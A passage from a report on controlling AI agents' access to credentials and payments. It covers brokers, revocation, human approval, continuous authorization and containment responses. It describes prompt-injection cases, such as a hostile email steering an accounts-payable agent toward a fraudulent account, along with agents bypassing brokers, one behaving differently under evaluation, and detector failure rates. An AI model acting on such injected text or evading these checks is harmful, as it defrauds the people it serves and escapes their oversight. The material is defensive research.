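The evidence on misuse is weaker. Jin and colleagues also tried to make the agents use credentials on forbidden servers, but the attempts failed on all three systems, including the two without a broker. So the experiment shows that a broker keeps a key secret, but not that it prevents harmful use of the key. An agent misled by the 10:20 email can still request a payment to the wrong account, and the broker will make it if the policy allows.

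*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a stronger check for changes to cloud systems. A separate service examines each proposed change and signs a certificate describing it. Before acting, the broker confirms that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used the certificate before, and that the target system has not changed too much since the approval. The broker added 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud and 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Most of the delay came from checking the target and obtaining the credential. Neither delay would matter for a payment that waits until 17:00. He and Yu acknowledge that their broker cannot determine whether the certified change was a good idea.

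### One place to cut access, and the ways round it

At 10:21 the security team can tell the broker to refuse the agent's requests. If the broker is the agent's only route to the payment system, the team does not have to find every token the agent has collected. He and Yu measured how long their broker took to start refusing requests after a revocation. The average delay was 2.6 seconds and the longest was 5.2, because each copy of the broker checked for revocations every five seconds. If a copy could not reach the revocation service, it stopped approving requests.

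However, their revocation raises one version number for the whole system, which cancels every outstanding certificate, including those of agents that nobody suspects. CapSeal can revoke a single handle, which would suit the accounts-payable case better. Credentials that the broker has already obtained may also remain valid after the decision (Amazon's last at least 15 minutes), so a stolen copy could still be used.

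The bigger weakness is that the agent may have access to a key that works without the broker, and the broker can do nothing about such a key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. People often leave such keys in configuration files, where any program running under the same user account can read them. In a 2025 attack on Nx, a software development tool, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The packages also ran AI tools installed on those machines to search for secrets.

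Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about their elastic least privilege proposal, whose guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the component that issues credentials. Tool servers with stored tokens break that condition, as does an agent that uses the payment website in the analyst's signed-in browser.

The target systems have to prevent agents from bypassing the broker. He and Yu configure Amazon's cloud to refuse high-risk changes from any identity except the broker's, and give agents accounts that can only read and propose. A finance department could make its payment system accept automated requests only from the broker, block the agent's direct network route to that system, and delete old keys. The broker blocked every attack in He and Yu's tests, which covered nine kinds of attack or fault with 1,000 cases each. But every case went through the broker,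 so the result does not cover an agent that bypasses it with a forgotten administrator key.

### What a human approver sees

A broker can pause a sensitive request until a person approves it. Whether this helps depends heavily on what that person sees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, where the dangerous code is in the script rather than the command.

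*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case that resembles the accounts-payable agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so an approver who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

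The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four approval screens.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
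| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. People could well do worse at work, because an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand has less reason to look closely than a volunteer who sees six in twelve.

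The approval also has to apply to one exact action. If the analyst approves 4,200 euros to a supplier's usual account, the agent must not be able to change the account number and reuse the approval. In Ganesan's design, the approver's device signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the action. Changing any detail changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. The developer embesozzi describes a similar framework at his own company, in which the agent pauses before a sensitive step and the user approves it with a passkey, a sign-in key stored on the user's own device. (An approval can still become outdated if the world changes before the action takes effect, which is a separate problem.)

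### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

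Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had little to lose. That may explain some of the low refusal rate, but it does not easily explain the decline over a session. Although auto mode blocked most of the test commands, it left the most unneeded access open in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, so a filter that catches obviously destructive commands may still allow many that are less obvious.

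*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that human review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another method, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

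Asking people once, in advance, may protect them less than asking at each request. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote a policy beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts as they arose. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The people answering prompts also did poorly, approving 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. However, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, so people seem to engage more with a plan. They may be rejecting these plans because they are poor ideas, not because they are dangerous.

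For accounts payable, the broker should handle routine payments by rule and send only a few events, such as a change of bank details, to a person for approval. The approver should see that the new account number came from an email that arrived at 10:20. The company should not treat that approval as its only protection.

### Hardware-bound keys and signed mandates

A broker still has to know which agent is asking, and a thief who copies the agent's identity credential can pose as the agent. Ganesan proposes to prevent this by keeping the agent's keys in secure hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop. The chip can sign a request with a key but never releases the key. The agent uses a different key for each service, and unlike bearer tokens, its access tokens work only with the matching key.

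The software that runs the agent, not the model, determines which service each signature is for. A hostile email could lead the model to contact a fake payment site, but the agent would have no key for that site.

The keys are useless until a person uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which states what a particular agent key may do. For the accounts-payable agent, the mandate might allow payment proposals at one payment system until 17:00 and require fresh approval for any new bank account. If the agent passes work to its sub-agent, the sub-agent's mandate can only be narrower. Services can also require a minimum level of hardware protection, ranging from keys in ordinary software to a protected environment that isolates both the agent's code and its keys.

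These measures stop theft better than they stop manipulation. A hijacked agent can still use its own key for anything the mandate allows. On most desktop computers, the operating system also cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious software might get one by impersonating the agent. Ganesan has not built the full system. The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless recommends hardware-backed identities for agents that are both highly capable and high-risk, including those that handle financial operations.

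### Is the broker too dangerous?

If every payment request goes through one service, a fault in that service stops them all. As He and Yu acknowledge, their broker is a single point of failure. They ran three copies of it, but it also depended on Amazon's credential service, which began refusing requests once the broker reached about 240 a second. One runaway agent might therefore hold up the others unless the broker limits each agent's request rate. For supplier payments, an outage is usually the lesser harm, since a late payment is easier to put right than a fraudulent one. Urgent work needs an emergency route for human staff, with its own sign-in, its own audit record and credentials that no agent can reach.

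Whoever controls the broker can use every credential it can obtain, and Jin and colleagues call it a high-value target. Their guarantees do not cover an attacker with full control of the machine, and they suggest running the broker's sensitive parts in a hardware-protected environment. Without a broker, the same credentials would be held by many agents that read untrusted text. A broker is easier to defend than those agents because it is conventional software that does not act on instructions in an email, but a successful attack on it would do more damage. A company can limit that damage by using separate brokers for payments and for mail.

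### Is automatic access just standing privilege?

If an agent stores no payment credentials but the broker automatically grants its requests for them at any time of day, the agent in practice has all the access the broker would approve. An attacker who controls the agent can request the same access.

This objection is largely right. Short-lived access still helps, because stolen credentials soon stop working and the security team has one place to refuse further requests. But neither advantage restrains a hijacked agent before someone notices the hijacking. To do that, the broker has to check each payment's arguments against records the agent cannot make up, as in the previous section's rules for purchase orders and the supplier file.

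Limits on repeated requests also help. In a simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, a hijacked coding agent asks every minute to read another private code repository. Each request uses more of the agent's budget than the last, and too little is left for the ninth. The system then combines that request and the later ones into a single question to the owner, who sees that an agent assigned to summarise public comments is asking for 22 private repositories. By then the agent has already gained access to eight. The ceiling on combined permissions, not the budget, stops it from publishing them.

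A company can test its arrangement by having the agent request a payment that has no matching invoice. If the broker approves the request, the agent effectively has standing privilege and only has to ask before using it.

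## Re-evaluating permission during a session

Continuous authorization means deciding again during a session what an agent may do, because circumstances can change while the agent's identity and token stay the same. At 10:15 the accounts-payable agent had good grounds for queuing a payment of 4,200 euros. Six minutes later it had read a hostile email, and the security team no longer wanted it to pay anyone. A new decision can reduce the agent's authority or restore it.

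Continuous authentication is a different check that repeatedly confirms that the party presenting the token is still the one that signed in. The agent would pass it at 10:21 because nobody has stolen its key. Monitoring observes what the agent does and may raise an alarm, but it doesn't make permission decisions. If a monitor flags the 10:20 email, the agent can keep queuing payments until another component acts on the flag.

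It is also harder to establish that an agent is still "the same" than that a person is. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that an agent's model, memory or phase of work can change while its identity stays fixed, so the old authorization may not suit the system now acting. For example, if the vendor replaces the agent's model during a session, the new model keeps the old one's key and permissions. Authentication would still succeed, so the authorization decision has to account for the change.

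### Usage control

The idea is older than language-model agents. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), observed that access control usually made one decision, at the moment of the request, and that access then continued without further checks. They proposed a model called usage control, or UCON, in which a system can decide before use begins and again while it continues. Three kinds of rule enter into the decision:

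- Authorizations are rules about the attributes of the user or program and of the thing it wants to use. For the agent, one such rule is that the supplier must be on the approved list.
- Obligations are acts that someone must perform before or during use, such as attaching the matched invoice to a payment.
- Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the company's systems are under attack.

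Park and Sandhu write the two kinds of authorization check as

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

*s* is the user or program, *o* is the object, *r* is the right (such as "read" or "pay") and ATT stands for attributes. In the first line, preA is a rule that must hold before use begins. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient, so a company can add further rules. In the second line, onA is a rule that must hold throughout use, and failing it is enough to end access.

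Use can also change attributes. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, only ten people may use an object at once. The system admits an eleventh person and then stops whoever started earliest, although that person has done nothing wrong. A changing attribute would also fix the gap in the coalition's payment rule, which limits each payment but not the total. If the system keeps a daily total and requires it to stay below 50,000 euros, it refuses the eleventh payment of 4,900 euros.

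Park and Sandhu gave continued checking for revocation as an example of ongoing authorization, but noted that systems rarely implemented it. They did not specify how often to check and left delegation for later work.

Rules of this kind are harder to write correctly. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies difficulties with continuous control, obligations and simultaneous actions. Suppose the daily total is 44,000 and the agent submits two payments of 4,900 at once. Either payment alone would stay within the limit, but together they exceed it. If the system checks both before it updates the total, it will allow both.

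Zero-trust architecture, a later approach to corporate security, also moved away from the single decision. It makes an access decision on every request and does not trust a program just because it is inside the company's network. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this approach still assumes requests come from software whose behaviour someone has specified, and that agents break this assumption. The paper regards UCON as the closest ancestor of its own approach, but notes that UCON does not account for a program that chooses its own operations or produces effects in other people's systems.

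### The argument for deciding again

The case for continuous authorization rests on the premise that the conditions justifying access can change before a session ends. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that queues a report for a recipient. While the message waits, the contact may change or someone may withdraw approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that new sub-goals emerge as an agent works, so its goals can change too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, add that a stored credential can give an agent access long after the user meant that access to end. Their survey of 435 works found that researchers have paid more attention to how agents store and retrieve such information than to how it is governed. These examples strongly support the premise, but they don't establish how often such changes happen.

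The next premise, that an agent can do a lot of harm before its session ends, depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read one public folder can do little damage, however long it runs. But the accounts-payable agent can queue payments all day, and South's advertising agent could spend a large budget before anyone checked.

The system therefore seems to need to re-evaluate permission during the session, but this also requires it to learn of a change in time to act on it. If an agent leaks a file in two seconds and the alarm takes a minute, a new decision cannot recover that file, although it can protect the next one. The argument is therefore strongest where harm builds up over many actions or takes effect after a delay, and both are true of supplier payments.

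### Would short sessions be enough?

A company might instead make sessions shorter. Suppose the agent received a new ten-minute token at 10:20 and makes one call a second. It can make another 540 calls between 10:21 and the token's expiry at 10:30. With a one-minute token, it could make at most 60.

However, if renewal is automatic, the agent's refresh token keeps it working all day. Short sessions solve the problem only if the authorization server reviews the agent's current circumstances before each renewal, which makes them a form of continuous authorization with a check every minute rather than a replacement for it.

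Short-lived tokens may also cause a long task to fail if the agent cannot renew its access without a person present, and they do not stop a payment already in the queue. They are still worth having as a backstop because they expire even if every other check fails or a revocation message gets lost.

### When to check again

A system can re-check permission on every action, at fixed intervals, or when it receives news of a relevant change.

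| Schedule | Delay before a change takes effect | Load | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | None at the next action, if the system's data are current | One decision per call | Changes after the check, while an action runs or waits in a queue |
| Fixed intervals | Up to one interval, and about half of one on average | Depends on the number of sessions, not on how busy they are | Anything the agent does between checks |
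| On events | The time the news takes to arrive and for the system to process it | Low until many things change at once | Changes that nobody reports, and lost messages |

Checking permission for every action can create a heavy load. Tulshibagwale and Gazitt (2025) explain in *How AuthZEN, and Shared Signals & CAEP complement each other* that loading one web page may involve hundreds of resources, each with its own access decision. If every internal service behind the page also queried the policy decision point, a single user request could produce thousands of queries.

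The decision point also needs current information. One cloud service may record whether the user's session is valid, another whether the device is under company management, and a third whether the user still has a business need. Fetching all of this for each request would slow the application down and make it fail whenever one of those services failed. If the decision point keeps local copies instead, they may be out of date.

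Tulshibagwale and Gazitt therefore have the decision point evaluate every request using local data, while other systems send it events that keep the data current. Getting those events from one company to another is a separate problem. They also describe transaction tokens, a proposed standard in which a short-lived signed token carries one decision through a whole chain of calls. This saves internal services from repeating the decision, but it also fixes the decision for the length of the transaction. That is reasonable for a request that takes half a second, but not for a payment that waits until 17:00.

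For most agents, a software check on every action looks practical. The hundreds of calls that South's advertising agent makes within seconds need about as many decisions as one of those web pages. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* finds that asking a person to confirm every action gives strong assurance that the authorization still fits, but requires the most prompts possible, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that people would soon stop reading them.

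Interval checks are still useful for long-running actions. A bulk export may run for twenty minutes as a single call, so a system that checks only at the start of each action would check it once. A check every minute could stop the export partway through. For accounts payable, the company could check every payment, use events to keep the supplier list and the agent's status current, and refresh this data every few minutes in case an event was missed.

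### Authority that depends on evidence

However often the decision point checks a payment, it needs a limit to check it against. Usually someone sets the limit and it stays the same until someone edits it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes a system called ACCA that derives the limit from current evidence of how much authority the agent can handle. For example, a trading agent that did well in tests on calm markets might have a high limit in a calm market and a much lower one in a crash, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

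ACCA has five main parts:

1. The ceiling is the most that the agent may ever do. The person or company it works for sets the ceiling, and no amount of good evidence can raise it.
2. Evidence includes test results, security scans and human reviews. It counts only if it is valid (genuine and unexpired) and applicable (its assumptions hold at present).
3. Claims are statements that the evidence supports, such as "this model trades reliably within its risk limits".
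4. Effective authority is what the agent may do now. The company's policy determines it from the claims and current circumstances, always within the ceiling. It covers permitted actions, maximum amounts and whether a person must approve, among other things.
5. The epoch is a version number for effective authority. It goes up by one whenever that authority changes, whether the change is an increase or a reduction, and otherwise stays the same.

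In symbols, the evidence that counts at time *t* is

*E*\* = { *e* : Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*) }

and effective authority is

*A* = *F*(ceiling, *X*, *E*\*, *C*, *P*), with *A* no more permissive than the ceiling

where *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, *C* is the set of supported claims and *P* is the policy.

Re-evaluating permission depends mostly on distinguishing valid evidence from applicable evidence. A report on how an agent traded in calm markets remains true when the market crashes, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade. Similarly, if a vendor replaces the model inside an accounts-payable agent, last month's test of the agent's resistance to hostile emails is still valid, but it was run on the old model.

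#### An order approved under epoch 41

Shajari illustrates the epoch with an order that waits in a queue. The example gives no amounts, so all the amounts below except the order size come from one of Shajari's tests.

The trading agent has a ceiling of $30,000 per order. Evidence from normal market conditions supports the claim that it can trade safely without supervision, so the policy allows orders of up to $10,000. During epoch 41, the agent asks to place an $8,000 order. The system approves it, attaches the epoch number to the approval and queues the order.

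Before a worker program sends the order to the broker, the market enters a state that the agent's tests did not cover. The evidence is still valid but no longer applies, so the claim loses its support. The policy now sets a $1,000 limit, removes permission for live trading and lets the agent only propose orders. Because effective authority has changed, the epoch becomes 42.

When the worker takes the order from the queue, the enforcement point compares the two numbers and refuses it. The agent can ask again, but the system must then make a complete new decision under epoch 42, and an $8,000 order would fail. A system that cancelled approvals only after a policy edit or a change to the agent's credentials would have sent the order, because neither had happened.

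OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, describes a similar failure in which a company lowers a user's spending limit but a procurement agent completes its purchase with a token issued before the change. In the accounts-payable case, the 4,200 euro payment would carry the epoch from 10:15. If the team's action at 10:21 raised the epoch, the payment system could detect at 17:00 that the approval was out of date, provided it checked the epoch before releasing the money.

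The epoch can also cancel more approvals than necessary. ACCA keeps one number for all of an agent's authority, so if the accounts-payable agent lost access to the contract archive, every payment in its queue would need fresh approval. The epoch can also fail to cancel an approval that is no longer valid. If the compliance team cleared a particular $8,000 order and later withdrew its clearance, the epoch would stay the same because the agent's general authority had not changed. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but did not include it in the prototype.

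#### What the tests covered

Shajari tested ACCA in one simulated domain, using a simulated broker and a trading agent built on an open-source hedge-fund project. When the market moved into unfamiliar conditions, the agent's authority shrank, as in the example above, and it came back when conditions returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the epoch unchanged. When the agent tried to use an approval from an earlier epoch, the enforcement point refused it, and no call reached the broker.

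In another test, two policies received the same evidence about unfamiliar market conditions. The cautious policy set a $1,000 limit and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one set a $5,000 limit and let live trading continue. ACCA therefore still requires a judgment about how much authority a piece of evidence justifies, but it makes that judgment explicit so that other people can examine it.

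The computation is fast. Using a security-operations configuration instead of the trading one, Shajari measured about 0.08 microseconds to compare two epochs and 3.6 microseconds to recalculate authority. Those times exclude network and database delays. In practice, collecting good evidence would probably take far longer than processing it.

The tests indicate that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market or finance department. ACCA responds only to changes that it observes, and only if someone has recorded which evidence depends on them. Shajari also acknowledges that an agent might behave well under evaluation and differently at work, in which case valid and applicable evidence would still overstate how trustworthy it is. ACCA could in principle also respond to the 10:20 email if a monitor reported that text from outsiders was influencing the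 agent's actions. Shajari describes this use but did not test it, and its effectiveness would depend on how often the monitor was wrong.

### Why intent may narrow authority but not widen it

What the user wants can also change during a session. Suppose the analyst asks the agent at 10:00 to process invoices, and at 11:00 asks it only to summarise last month's spending. The agent's credentials still cover payments, but the second request doesn't require any.

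*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway turns each user request into a certificate, a short-lived list of the actions, records and amounts that the request covers. If the user asks for a summary of recent records, the gateway removes the export tool from the agent's list and refuses any attempt to call it by name. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway refuses one of 2,350. A request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks needs two certificates, and the gateway issues the deletion certificate only after the user has picked a record.

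The governing rule is

*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*)

which means that the permissions for a request *u* can be no broader than the standing permissions of the application *a*. The user's intent can take permissions away for the moment, but it cannot add any that the company has not already approved.

The rule exists partly because users are not always entitled to what they ask for. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that serves many customers with different aims. If each customer's intent determined the agent's permissions, a malicious customer could get another customer's records by asking for them.

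Another reason is that the software interpreting the request may get it wrong. Under Zhu and Wang's design, a call goes ahead only if both the standing policy and the certificate allow it, so the certificate can never permit a call that the policy forbids. If the classifier mistakes a summary request for an export request, it may leave the export tool available when it should have removed it, but the export still fails unless the standing policy already permits it.

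*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves the same property for an intent that the user declares at the start of a session. It also offers three enforcement modes. Strict mode refuses actions outside the declared intent. The warning and audit modes allow and record them, which is useful for trying out a policy, but the declared intent doesn't restrict the agent until the company switches to strict mode.

Zhu and Wang's gateway takes the intent only from the user's authenticated message, so instructions in an attachment cannot affect the certificate. Zheng and colleagues also keep documents from widening access. They divide each permission into fields that different sources control, so a tool's description, for example, cannot fill in a field that belongs to the user.

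Under this rule, permissions can still change between requests. The analyst can ask for a summary at 11:00 and for more payments at noon, and the noon certificate will cover actions the earlier one did not. But if the analyst asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details and the standing policy forbids it, someone with authority over the policy has to change the policy first. This will sometimes delay legitimate work, but it also protects the company when a fraudster phones the analyst and persuades them to give that instruction.

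In 306 trials with real models, Zhu and Wang's system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted some drafts that went beyond the user's request, at rates between 9% and 27%. A draft has no effect until someone approves it, but a tired reviewer might approve one. Zhu and Wang could eliminate these drafts only by giving up a lot of useful work, and they conclude that the precision of the certificates is now the main limitation.

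### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

A company also has to choose what makes each decision. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) keeps language models out of the decision. Its policy is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and the system refuses the call if the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. An auditor can rerun a decision later, and persuasive wording in an email doesn't affect the result. But someone has to write the rules in advance, which is hard for an open-ended task. For example, code can compare an account number with the supplier file, but it is much less suited to judging whether an email about a new bank is genuine.

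*ToolFence* (2026) uses a language model to judge each proposed call, given the user's authenticated request and, where available, labels recording whether each value came from the user, a tool or the agent. The model is told to refuse if it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) has its model write a policy for the task, calculate a risk score and estimate its own uncertainty. The system calls in a security officer if either number is too high. This handles unfamiliar requests better than fixed rules can, but both numbers come from the model whose judgment is in question. Hostile text that reaches the model could cause it to misjudge a request and still report low uncertainty.

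*ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to extract facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an email. Fixed rules then decide whether to allow the call. If the model gets a fact wrong, the decision can still be wrong, but a company can more easily test how well a model answers one narrow question than how well it judges safety in general.

A judge that can only accept or refuse may also stop useful work. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model that plans the work has no tools. For each step, the planner submits a contract containing a goal, an exact quotation from the user and limits on what the step may touch. Code checks the contract's form, and a smaller trusted model compares it with the user's words and writes the tool call. When the planner added work the user had not asked for, this system still completed the user's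 task in 27 of 30 runs. A system that instead used a reviewer, which saw the planner's command, goal and quotation, completed it in only 16, because the reviewer could not reject the unwanted part of a command without also rejecting the wanted part.

The contracts increased the amount of finished work but did not reduce unauthorized actions, so they did not improve safety. Wang and colleagues also used only one pair of models, and their planners were overeager rather than hostile.

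The rule about intent suggests that, for the accounts-payable agent, code should check the amount, the supplier, the bank account and the epoch. A model can then refuse a payment that the code would allow, or send it to a person, but it cannot approve one that the code has refused. If the 10:20 email deceives the model, the company loses the model's extra protection, but the code still refuses a payment to an account outside the supplier file.

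## Deciding when to withdraw access, and how much

The more often a system re-checks an agent, the more often it will find something wrong. A leaked credential justifies ending the agent's access immediately, while a strange email in its inbox may call only for a closer look. A company should decide in advance which findings lead to which response, because nobody will have time to debate it when one comes in.

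### Triggers, from certain to doubtful

The most reliable triggers are facts that other systems record, such as the analyst leaving the company, the agent's token appearing in a public code repository, or the task ending. These can safely trigger automatic withdrawal because the grounds for access no longer exist. Errors such as a wrong leaving date in the personnel system still happen, but they are rare and easy to trace.

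Breaches of a written rule are also easy to detect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes controls for agents that manage cloud software, gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, changes, model use and spending. The budgets mainly guard against runaway loops, in which an agent keeps repeating work. The paper rates these as the most likely harm because they need no attacker. But the reason for a breach may be unclear. An accounts-payable agent that exceeds its payment budget may be stuck in a loop, or it may have more invoices to pay at the end of the quarter. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from incidents at three AI companies, recommends a review when an agent fails repeatedly or when it is unclear whether its target is real or simulated.

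Suspicion is the least reliable trigger for withdrawing access. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector meant to catch agents leaking stored information. It flagged agents in harmless sessions because they recalled something from memory before sending a message. An agent that emails its team about a deadline performs the same operations as one that leaks the information. Only the recipient differs, and the detector did not check the recipient.

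Unusual speed can be misleading too. In December 2025, according to *SoK* (2025), an agent built into the Doubao AI Phone tapped the screen faster than a person could while trying to buy tickets and sale items, as its users had asked. This reportedly triggered anti-bot rules at services such as WeChat and Alipay, which froze many users' accounts.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors for injected instructions on harmless data that tools had returned to agents. At their default settings, the detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to the message "Password updated." and would have stopped 60% of the legitimate tasks in AgentDojo.

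The best detector, Horizon-Labs, raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's harmless data. It caught 82% of the attacks there and all of those on a second agent benchmark, with false alarms held to 1%. However, Liu used only fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew the detector would probably get more past it. Good results on one benchmark are also weak evidence of good results on another. PIGuard caught 95% of attacks on a benchmark whose material it had trained on, but only 2% on AgentDojo. A company should therefore test a detector on the emails and records its own agents read.

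### Graduated responses

Many policy systems can only allow or refuse a request. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that systems governing agents need a wider range of responses, including pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions and passing the decision to a person. For the accounts-payable agent, five responses cover most cases.

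| Response | What the agent can still do | When it fits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Everything except pay one supplier or edit its record | A doubtful message about that supplier | One payment may be late |
| Make access read-only | Read and match invoices, but not queue payments, edit records or send mail | Signs that an outsider's text is steering the agent | All new payments wait |
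| Require approval | Prepare payments for a person to release | An exceeded budget | Staff time, and more prompts for tired approvers |
| Suspend | Nothing until someone lifts the suspension | Repeated attempts to get round a refusal | The whole task waits |
| Revoke | Nothing until someone issues new access | A leaked credential, a departed owner or a finished task | Staff must set up access again |

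A company can combine these responses. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents working on live systems can read freely, need approval to make changes and cannot delete anything.

A system can also ask for more information before it restricts access. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) describe Google's plans for a system that distinguishes challenges from containments. A challenge requires someone to justify a request, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. A containment removes some or all access. In their example, a sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. The user behind the agent must confirm that they intended this and get permission from the team that owns the document. When the user fails these challenges and a closer analysis finds further signs of trouble, the system contains the user.

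### Which response fits the 10:20 email?

Suppliers do change banks, so an email with new bank details isn't proof of fraud. When one arrives, the system should block payments to that supplier and changes to its record. An employee should then phone the supplier on the number already on file. Asking the analyst to confirm the change is a weaker check, because the same email could fool the analyst.

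If the agent tries to enter the new account number without authorization, the system should respond more strongly by making the whole session read-only, because the email may also be influencing the agent's other work. If the company's software cannot do that, suspending the task grant has nearly the same effect.

The security team's decision to withdraw access at 10:21 is reasonable if the team can easily reverse it. Payments go out at 17:00, so staff have more than six hours to investigate before the suspension delays any supplier's payment. Nothing so far justifies revoking the agent's registration.

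### Why most automatic cuts could be wrong

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Harmful sessions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless sessions flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of flagged sessions that are harmful: 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

If the company revokes access every time the detector flags a session, it cuts off about 100 harmless sessions a day to stop 10 harmful ones. About 91% of these revocations are wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of sessions correctly, because harmless sessions are so much more common. Catching every harmful session would hardly change that percentage. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the revocations correct, and reducing it to 0.01% would make about 91% correct.

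The share of cuts that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful, half of the original detector's cuts would be correct. The same flag therefore deserves more weight when the company knows that a wave of fraudulent emails is under way.

False alarms add up faster if the detector judges each action separately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier in its coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one:

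1 − 0.996<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.33

Anthropic's system avoids ending the session at every refusal by blocking only the refused action and letting the agent look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one refusal. Ending the session at each refusal would have stopped all of these early, though some of the refusals were presumably correct.

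Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic's classifier first applies a quick filter, which wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and then examines the flagged actions more carefully. The second step reduces false alarms to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses rises from 6.6% to 17%. (The figures for misses come from only 52 real examples.)

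A flag that is right 9% of the time can still justify an automatic response if a mistake costs little. At that rate, the response interrupts about ten harmless sessions for each harmful one it stops, so it is worthwhile when stopping a harmful session saves more than about ten times the cost of interrupting a harmless one. Holding a payment for an hour easily meets this threshold, since a fraudulent payment could cost thousands of euros, but shutting down invoice processing for the whole company probably does not.

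A company could instead have people review every flag before the system acts. At ten minutes each, reviewing 110 flags a day would take about 18 hours, and a harmful agent could keep working until someone reached its flag. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions automatically, because agents act too fast for manual oversight. Their argument is convincing for brief restrictions that are easy to undo, but weaker for containments that only the security team can lift, since each false alarm then leaves someone unable to work until the team deals with it.

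### A test with decoy credentials

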